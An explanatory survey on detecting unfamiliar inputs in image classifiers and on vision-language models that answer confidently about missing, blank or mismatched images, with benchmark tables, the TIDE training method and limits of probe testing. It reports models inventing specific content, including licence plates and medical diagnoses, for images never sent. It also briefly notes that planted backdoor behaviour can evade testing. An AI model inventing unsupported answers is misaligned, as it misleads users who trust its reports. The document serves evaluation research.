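NINCO contains no blank frames or static, so the team added 17 synthetic unit tests of 400 images each. Four tests consist of independent noise or the shuffled pixels of a photograph, four of single-colour frames (black, white, random shades of grey and random colours), four of stripes, and five of smoothed noise or blobs.

A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The team suggests this limit but lets users choose their own. They count failed tests instead of averaging the acceptance rates because an average could hide a serious fault, such as accepting 20% of single-colour frames.

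The table gives false-positive rates for two of the networks. The vision transformer (ViT) was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was trained only on the usual 1,000 classes.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Greys | Random colours | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, plain confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
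| ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, plain confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

On the transformer, ViM rejected every black frame and accepted every white one. It also rejected nearly all the random colours, so a tester who used only these would have missed the fault. White is one of about 16.8 million colours, so a random draw will almost never produce it, but an overexposed camera might produce a white frame.

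The 400 black frames differ only in size and file format, so a network receives almost the same input each time. This is why the results for black and white are all 0% or 100%. A clean result on these frames amounts to one successful test, so the rule of three does not apply.

ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis were often among the best detectors on real photographs, but each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Conversely, a large CLIP model with the MCM detector passed all 17 unit tests but accepted 67.1% of the images in NINCO.

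### New objects or a new style?

Most of NINCO's pictures come from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector might reject them for their style rather than their contents. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this cue in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking all their negatives from ImageNet-21K, whose pictures were collected and checked in the same way as ImageNet's.

To avoid the overlaps that spoiled ImageNet-O, the team used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They removed the 1,000 ImageNet classes and everything above or below them in the hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies these inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. A final six-hour review removed mislabelled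 pictures and left 31,807 in 637 classes. One person would have had to check more than one picture per second, so the review was much quicker than NINCO's.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC of four of the detectors. In the first two columns, the familiar pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, they come from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

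| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest class score | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

The three newer detectors beat plain confidence by 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but this advantage almost disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The last column is below 50% for every detector, so they usually score a drawing of a familiar object as less familiar than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. ViM did much worse than plain confidence in that column, which suggests that part of its advantage on other collections comes from detecting style.

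Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so AUROC should be about 50% for any collection. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to classify blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Their scores therefore respond to blur and noise even when the network has learned nothing.

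Plain confidence did best at catching wrong answers of any kind, rather than only new objects. Its AUROC with ImageNet-OOD was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the newer detector, which uses the largest class score. The newer detector was no better at giving outside pictures low scores. It gave higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the network had misclassified, which helps in a test that counts these photographs as familiar but makes the mistakes harder to catch.

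Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 usual classes, which may be why these results seem to contradict the Mahalanobis detector's good performance on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ResNet-50 fits the same pattern, since the Mahalanobis detector accepted 85.9% of NINCO on that network, while plain confidence accepted 72.4%.

### Whether better detectors can solve the problem

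Li and colleagues argue that improving the detectors will not be enough, because they do not test whether a picture comes from a different source than the training pictures. Detectors based on class scores measure whether the network is unsure which label to give, and detectors based on features measure whether a picture's features are far from those of the training pictures.

A familiar picture can be ambiguous, for instance because it shows objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared such ImageNet pictures with ImageNet-OOD, detectors based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 60%. An unfamiliar picture can also have familiar features. Li's team trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector scored 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

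Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and outside pictures to estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve. A real detector is never trained on the outside pictures. Even with the features of a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more complex classifier might use differences in the same features that a linear one can't.

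Their second result was that keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the negatives, and the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for iNaturalist plants. A detector tuned to the negatives a tester expects may therefore do poorly on others.

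Li and colleagues report that detectors based on class scores do no better than guessing on the "striped" category of a texture collection. This result is weaker than their other evidence because Bitterwolf and colleagues found zebras in that category, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct recognitions of zebras.

### Results since 2025

Newer detectors do better on average, but their results still depend heavily on the negatives. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a detector called VNS and tests it on Swin-T, a small transformer. VNS accepted 41.9% of NINCO, compared with 61.2% for plain confidence. It accepted 15.2% of iNaturalist pictures but 70.0% of SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to be close to ImageNet's. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of their SSB-Hard sample, so the 70.0% figure probably overstates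 the errors.

The same tests show that a detector can transfer badly between types of network. ASH-B had the highest AUROC on OpenImage-O in Yang and colleagues' tests on convolutional networks, but ASH, the method behind it, accepted 93.7% of that collection on the transformer Swin-T.

Detectors that use CLIP show a similar gap between easy and hard negatives. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 18.2% of a texture collection but 60.9% of NINCO.

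The lowest rates in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are much better, at 16.9% for NINCO and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. Contamination still affects the older sets. The lowest rate on ImageNet-O is 18.0% for the full set and 12.3% for the pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also introduces a harder test, with 655 out-of-distribution pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, which developers keep for testing. The best detector accepted 65.0% of them as familiar. These pictures were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so differences in source give a detector little help, which may partly explain the high rate.

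## Do vision-language models notice when there is nothing to see?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. A classifier has to pick a label for a blank frame, but a vision-language model can say that the frame is blank. Null images, meaning images without content, therefore have a right answer in this test. But the question also contains information, so a model asked about a fracture in an X-ray can name a common fracture without using the X-ray, and it may be right.

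Most vision-language models have two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called image tokens, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. Developers usually train the language model on a vast amount of text before it receives any images, so it can already predict fairly well which answers are likely.

### Missing, blank, noisy and wrong images

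Testers can withhold visual evidence in several ways. They can send the question with no image, as happens when an upload fails, and the model should then say that the image is missing. They can send a blank frame, like one from a covered camera. The model should then say that the frame is blank, although "no" is also a correct answer if the question is whether the image shows a dog. They can also send noise, which has no content either but lacks the uniform colour that makes a blank frame easy to detect.

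The last option is a real image unrelated to the question, such as another patient's scan. Nothing about the image itself is unusual, so the model can only detect the problem by comparing the image with the question.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses "mirage" for an answer that describes, without any sign of doubt, an image the model never received. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its description of a real picture. A mirage answer can be correct, but the model can't have got it from an image.

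Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers attached none. An answer counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time.

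Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also reported that a chest X-ray was normal, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from a brain scan.

The rate of mirage answers depends heavily on the prompt. An instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, which testers often use to improve accuracy, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised it. Mirage answers were less common in the companies' chat apps than through the interfaces for programmers, but this line brought them back there too. The models therefore fail partly because they accept a false statement about the conversation.

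Asadi and colleagues sent Gemini 3 Pro the same request 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image to see which diagnoses it would invent. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but overall more responses named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Every prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest that training data may also contribute. Images tend to be included because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question is an abnormal one. They did not test this explanation directly.

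### Benchmark scores without images

If a model can answer a benchmark's questions without the images, a high score is weak evidence that it can see. Asadi and colleagues tested four closed models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

The models averaged between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones near the top.

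The mirage score, a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, counts lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%, even though its entire advantage over guessing comes from the images.

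Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images was always higher than the extra accuracy the images provided, but their own counts include at least one exception. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 percentage points.

Better evidence comes from Asadi and colleagues, who trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large vision-language models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the text must contain patterns that reveal many of the answers. The comparison is a poor measure of the radiologists' skill, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions with the same patterns.

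Testers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method may miss some of those questions. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing than when it was not. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses different clues when it behaves as if there were an image. Their evidence for this explanation comes from one model, and the two prompts also differed in that only the guessing prompt asked for reasons.

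They propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, a collection of college-level questions with four options each. But the method would remove about 58% of such questions even if the three models guessed independently at random, because the chance that all three guess wrong is $(3/4)^3$, or 42%. The method also keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with the images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

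Ahmed and colleagues tested three newer closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and two open ones. They asked 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks with and without the images. The table shows the five models' average results on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correct without images | Correct with images | Openly declined without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
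| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA (medical cases) | 41% | 43% | 3% |

A high score on DocVQA is therefore good evidence that a model can read an image, but a high score on MedXpertQA is almost no evidence of this. The models also declined to answer far more often on DocVQA, where the text gave them few clues. GPT-5.5 returned no text for 79% of the questions without images, so little can be concluded about it from these results. This may be partly because Ahmed and colleagues limited the length of the answers.

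Some benchmarks require an image, but models can still beat chance on them when the image is badly degraded. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, and accuracy fell to near chance without an image. On one of the benchmarks, POPE, which tests whether models can tell if a named object is present, two of the models lost only about three percentage points when the researchers randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the remaining quarter may still have carried information about the whole picture. But accuracy also stayed well above chance for most models when the researchers blacked out much of the picture or mixed it with noise before encoding it.

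Lan and colleagues then removed only the object that the question asked about. Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present in 99% of the original pictures, in 94% after the researchers blacked out its exact pixels, and in 84% after they covered the whole rectangle around it. Blacking out the exact pixels preserves the object's outline, which may explain part of the difference between 94% and 84%. In another test, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, and six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures. Like classifiers that identify an insect from its background, these models seem to infer the object partly from the scene.

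### Black frames, noise and wrong photographs

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, covering object presence, positions, counting and general knowledge. Each model answered every question separately with the original photograph, a black frame, grey Gaussian noise, and an unrelated photograph that contained none of the objects in the question.

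The table shows how often each model answered as if it had seen the evidence. This means inventing content for black frames and noise instead of declining to answer, or claiming to see absent objects in wrong photographs.

| Model | Black frame | Noise | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% |
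| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 37.1% |

These differences do not show up in accuracy on the original photographs. Molmo2-4B answered 71.3% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 72.1%, but Molmo2-4B invented an answer for more than twice as many black frames as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did.

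Testing with one kind of null image also can't replace testing with another. Qwen2.5-VL-72B invented answers for black frames four times as often as for noise, while a smaller model in the same family did so more often for noise. Detectors for classifiers were similarly uneven in the blank-frame unit tests. A model that declines to answer about black frames may still fail to detect a wrong photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B almost always declined black frames, but it claimed to see absent objects in one in seven of the wrong photographs.

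Hong and Quan acknowledge that a model can answer some of their questions from general knowledge, and they count such answers as failures. Their test scores whether the model declines to answer when shown a black frame, so the failure rates may include correct answers.

### How a model can react to a blank and still answer

Hong and Quan wanted to know whether the models that answered had failed to react to the black frame or had reacted and answered anyway. They made two measurements. One uses a list of sentences such as "The image is completely black" and compares how probable the model finds them with the black frame and with the original photograph:

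$$\text{LAD} = \max_{a}\,\bigl[S(a \mid \text{black}) - S(a \mid \text{original})\bigr]$$

$S(a)$ is the average log probability of the tokens, or pieces of words, in sentence $a$. If $S$ rises from −4 to −2 for one of the sentences, its tokens became about 7.4 times as probable on average, and LAD is at least 2. Hong and Quan count the blank as "registered" if LAD is above 1.5.

The other measurement, the visual necessity score, is how much the probabilities of the words in the answer change when a black frame replaces the photograph. It is zero if they don't change, and Hong and Quan set the threshold at 1.

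They applied these measurements to all 9,000 combinations of model and question:

- In 5.6% of the cases, the blank did not register.
- In 18.6%, it registered but hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the answer.
- In 28.1%, it registered and changed those probabilities, but the model still invented an answer.
- In 47.8%, the blank registered and changed the probabilities, and the model declined or said that the image was blank.

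Earlier versions of the paper reported a 75.9% rate of invented answers of this kind and no refusals. Hong and Quan have withdrawn those figures because their old test also counted explicit refusals as invented answers.

In 72% of its cases, Pixtral-12B invented an answer even though the blank had registered and changed the probabilities. The two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% and 98% of their cases. Pixtral's total for black frames is higher, at 91.0%, because it includes answers given when the blank had not registered or had little effect on the answer.

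A reader usually can't tell from the text that the image was blank. Two people from outside the project read a sample of the answers, and 20 of the 25 invented answers they agreed on contained no sign of it.

### Larger models and newer ones

| Model | Invented an answer to any black frame | Invented an answer although the blank registered and changed the probabilities | Declined after the same reaction |
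|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 76.4% | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% |

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often. This is clearly true of the two Llama models, but for Qwen2.5-VL it is true only of cases where the blank image registered and changed the probabilities. The larger Qwen model reacted to the blank more often, so it had more chances to fail in this way, but it invented slightly fewer answers in total. Using other questions and both blank and wrong images, Ahmed and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5-VL models gave fewer unsupported answers, with the rate falling from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion.

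Within the Qwen3-VL generation, the larger model also did better, although there was little left to improve. Generation had a much greater effect than size. Qwen3-VL-8B is about as large as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but invented answers for a tenth as many black frames. Hong and Quan suspect that the developers changed the later stages of training, but they can't tell from their data whether this or other differences between the generations caused the improvement.

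Even a newer model may decline to answer only under certain conditions. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to their questions, and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when there was no image to answer from. The model chose it for 5% of pictures that were 75% black, though these may still have contained the answer, and for 81% of pictures with heavy noise. Gemma-3-12B behaved similarly, but LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown" in any of these conditions.

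### What internal states reveal

Hong and Quan also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activations whether it had received a black frame or a photograph. The probes were at least 99% accurate at the best layer for all nine models, including Molmo2-4B, which almost never declined. But black frames and photographs differ in so many ways that they are easy to tell apart, and the probes don't show that the models use the difference when they answer.

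It is harder to tell whether a model is using an image that is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Nobody can directly observe whether an answer relied on the image, so they used an approximate label. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it.

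Mirage-like answers might come from different kinds of question, so the team had another model rephrase each question in four ways. They kept the questions for which only some versions produced mirage-like answers, and took one version that did and one that did not. Guessing on these pairs would be 50% accurate. A standard linear probe scored 72.2% on Ovis and 61.2% on Qwen3-VL over all the benchmarks. Probes that used the difference between matched activations scored 91.8% and 77.4%. The activations evidently contain some information about the behaviour, although the labels are uncertain.

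Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Removing clues from the questions would help only with the first kind. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues. But they have not tested the idea by changing the activations.

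Ahmed and colleagues used the published code to build a detector for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The detector rejects an image if the probe indicates that the image does not support the question. This reduced the share of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images from 74.1% to 13.1%, but the system also declined 26.8% of suitable images.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the image when the answer is predictable. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it found the correct answer. The smallest average penalty for a model that ignores the image exceeds the smallest for one that uses it by

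$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain the answer $A$ remains once the question $Q$, or the question and the image $V$, are known. Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33, compared with zero for a model that reads the image perfectly. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, ignoring the image would cost 0.69.

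Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so they don't teach a model what to do with them. Ahmed and colleagues first tested the standard Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without such training, on 500 questions. It answered 72.6% of the time with a black frame, 73.2% with a white one, 73.6% with noise and 74.6% with a grey one. The differences are within the margin of error. The same model's results differed more between black and noise in Hong and Quan's test, so how much the choice of null image matters seems to depend on the questions or on how testers judge the answers.

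Their training method, TIDE, has two stages. The first adjusts the part of the model that passes image tokens to the language model, so that each question matches its own image better than other images. The second trains the language model on four versions of each question. One pairs the right image with the ordinary answer. The other three use a black frame, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field, and train the model to respond that it can't answer.

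The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models, some of them several times with different random starting points, which gave 15 training runs. They then counted unsupported answers to blank and wrong images on 1,000 new questions. The rates fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% before training to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, the average changes were:

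| Image | Unsupported answers before | Unsupported answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Training almost eliminated unsupported answers about black frames but made much less difference for wrong images, such as a chest X-ray other than the one the question was about. An AI judge produced these rates. People who checked a sample of 420 answers from a smaller set of questions found fewer unsupported answers than the judge did, especially for wrong images, so the true rates are probably lower.

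The trained models also declined suitable images more often. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four runs, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest unsupported answers declined the largest share of suitable images. One run on InternVL3-8B reduced unsupported answers to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of the suitable images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

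To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training data. The table gives the share of unsupported answers for each unsuitable image and the share of suitable images that the model declined.

| Training examples | Black frame | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Suitable images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
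| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Suitable images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Suitable and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Suitable images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on suitable images alone made the model worse, because it learned to answer every time. Adding black frames corrected the problem only for black frames, much as training on noise made classifiers less confident on noise but not on unfamiliar photographs. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about suitable images did not carry over to unsuitable images either. The improvement came from training on the unsuitable images themselves. The first stage alone increased unsupported answers from 45.0% to 72.6%.

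On MMStar, a benchmark not used in its training, TIDE reduced unsupported answers from 38.0% to 5.2% and hardly changed accuracy. The unsuitable images were also black frames and wrong images, so the test did not cover other kinds of missing evidence.

Training can also teach a model to stop declining to answer. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the answers it had given with the original photograph over those it had given with a black frame. Its rate of invented answers to black frames rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They chose the training examples with the rule that mistook refusals for invented answers. In the main test, about two-thirds of the responses that this rule counted as the model's inventions were refusals, so the training probably penalised many of the refusals it was supposed to encourage.

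Some methods can reduce unsupported answers without training. Ahmed and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including a filter that uses SigLIP to reject images that do not fit the question.

| Method | Unsupported answers | Suitable images declined | Correct on suitable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Prompt that tells the model to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
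| Prompt that first asks whether the image fits | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |
| SigLIP filter | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| TIDE, one training run | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The filter prevented as many unsupported answers as TIDE did and rejected slightly fewer suitable images. But TIDE was more accurate, since a filter can only discard answers, not improve them.

Developers can also adjust a trained model by making the first word of its refusal less probable. In the TIDE run in the table, this reduced the share of suitable images the model declined from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%. At that setting, the model still answered more than a quarter of the questions that came with a wrong image from the same field.

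## How much does passing such probes say about safety?

Failing a probe is usually good evidence that a system has a fault. Passing one rules out that fault only for images very similar to the one tested, and no number of passes is enough to show that the system is safe.

### What a failed probe establishes

A single counterexample disproves a general claim. If a developer claims that a classifier never gives static more than 50% confidence, one static image that gets 90% disproves the claim. The image doesn't have to be realistic, and it doesn't matter how the tester found it.

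Sometimes the test is at fault, as with the zebras in the "striped" texture category, so a tester should check that an answer is really wrong before blaming the network.

A fault in the network also doesn't always make the whole system dangerous. If the camera software discards black frames before they reach the classifier, it doesn't matter how the classifier would have labelled them. Errors in single video frames may also be harmless. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame can still brake if it detects the pedestrian in the next, but not if it keeps missing the same person. If a detector missed pedestrians in 1% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in ten given frames in a row would be 1 in $10^{20}$. But fog or glare that causes one miss is usually still there a fraction of a second later, so long runs of misses are far more common.

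### How far a pass extends

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to identical pixel values, so if it rejects an all-black frame, the same version will reject that frame again. But a covered camera rarely produces perfect black, because the sensor adds faint noise and the software may compress the image.

Compression alone can change the result of a test. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. The network classified 57% of test photographs correctly when they added strong noise directly to the pixel values, but only 10% on a public version of the same test stored as compressed JPEG files. It labelled one noisy photograph "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52%, although people can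 hardly tell the two images apart.

Training on noise also made the network worse at some other image changes. Average accuracy on photographs with Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% with simulated fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% with reduced contrast. Adversarial training had a similar side effect on CIFAR-10. At the strongest contrast reduction, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

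All these test pictures contained objects, but null images show the same pattern. One detector rejected every black frame and accepted every white one, and networks trained with CEDA passed on plain noise but failed on tuned noise. Images that look like the same kind of test to a person may produce different results, so testers have to measure how well a pass on one kind of image generalizes to others. They also have to repeat the tests after any retraining, which can bring back old faults.

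### Random samples and the worst case

A classifier can handle random noise well even if a tiny change to the original photograph would make it fail. Ford and colleagues explain this by treating each photograph as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value, and supposing that a flat boundary separates correct answers from wrong ones. The original photograph is on the correct side, at a distance $d$ from the boundary.

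Adding noise moves the point in a random direction, but only movement straight towards the boundary brings it closer to an error. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this part of the movement follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, however many pixels the image has. The error rate $\mu$ is the share of that curve beyond $d$:

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

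Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise as a whole moves the image much further. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of colour values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them, so the length is about 39. The classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly at that distance, although it mislabels an image about 170 times closer to the original. If the smaller change were spread evenly over the image, each colour value would change by only about 0.0006, far too little to see.

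The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. At one error in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about −4.75 and the distance is 0.48, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. By the rule of three, a tester would need to test three million noisy images without an error to support a claim of one in a million.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used the gradient to search for the nearest error. The distances were mostly close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors further away than predicted.

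The formula can still be badly wrong for a single picture. With $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for an image with that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an image at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

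Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A classifier that makes errors in random noise must therefore have errors close to most noisy images.

Testing with random noise measures how much of the space around a photograph leads to errors, not how close the nearest error is. A network can pass such a test and still make errors on images very close to the photograph, because the region of errors may be so thin that random noise almost never lands in it.

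### Failures that are rare but easy to find

Even an extremely rare failure can be caused by a huge number of images. A CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so about $10^{7398}$ images are possible. If only one in $10^{1000}$ caused a certain failure, random testing would almost certainly never find it, but about $10^{6398}$ images would still cause it.

A search like those used to find fooling images can find images that make a network fail because it doesn't choose images at random. If attackers can choose the images a system receives, the failure rate on random images is a poor measure of the risk. For a camera that nobody tampers with, the failure rate on ordinary images matters more.

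A search that finds no adversarial examples doesn't prove that a network has none. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that made the gradient useless to the search but didn't remove the errors. None of these defences made networks more accurate on images with Gaussian noise, so a quick test with random noise could have raised suspicion. Finding the nearest error exactly is an NP-hard problem, which means no known method can do it efficiently for every network.

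Deliberately planted behaviour can escape both kinds of test if it appears only in response to a secret signal that the tester doesn't know.

### Why hand-made probes cannot give a failure rate

A system's failure rate in use depends on how often it receives each kind of image and how often it fails on that kind:

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of images of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the failure rate on them. Probe images give information about some of the failure rates, but not about the shares or about kinds of image that nobody thought to test.

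Suppose 98.5% of the images a system receives are ordinary, and it fails on 0.1% of these. Another 0.5% are dark, overexposed or noisy, and the remaining 1% are of kinds that nobody has tested. Without any probes, the overall failure rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.6%. If the system passes every probe for dark, overexposed and noisy images, and the tester generously assumes that it never fails on such images, the upper limit falls to about 1.1%. More probes of the same kinds can't lower it further.

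Testers choose probe images that might reveal faults rather than picking them at random. This makes faults easier to find, but testers can't calculate from the results how often a network will fail in use, even with the rule of three.

### Should test images be realistic?

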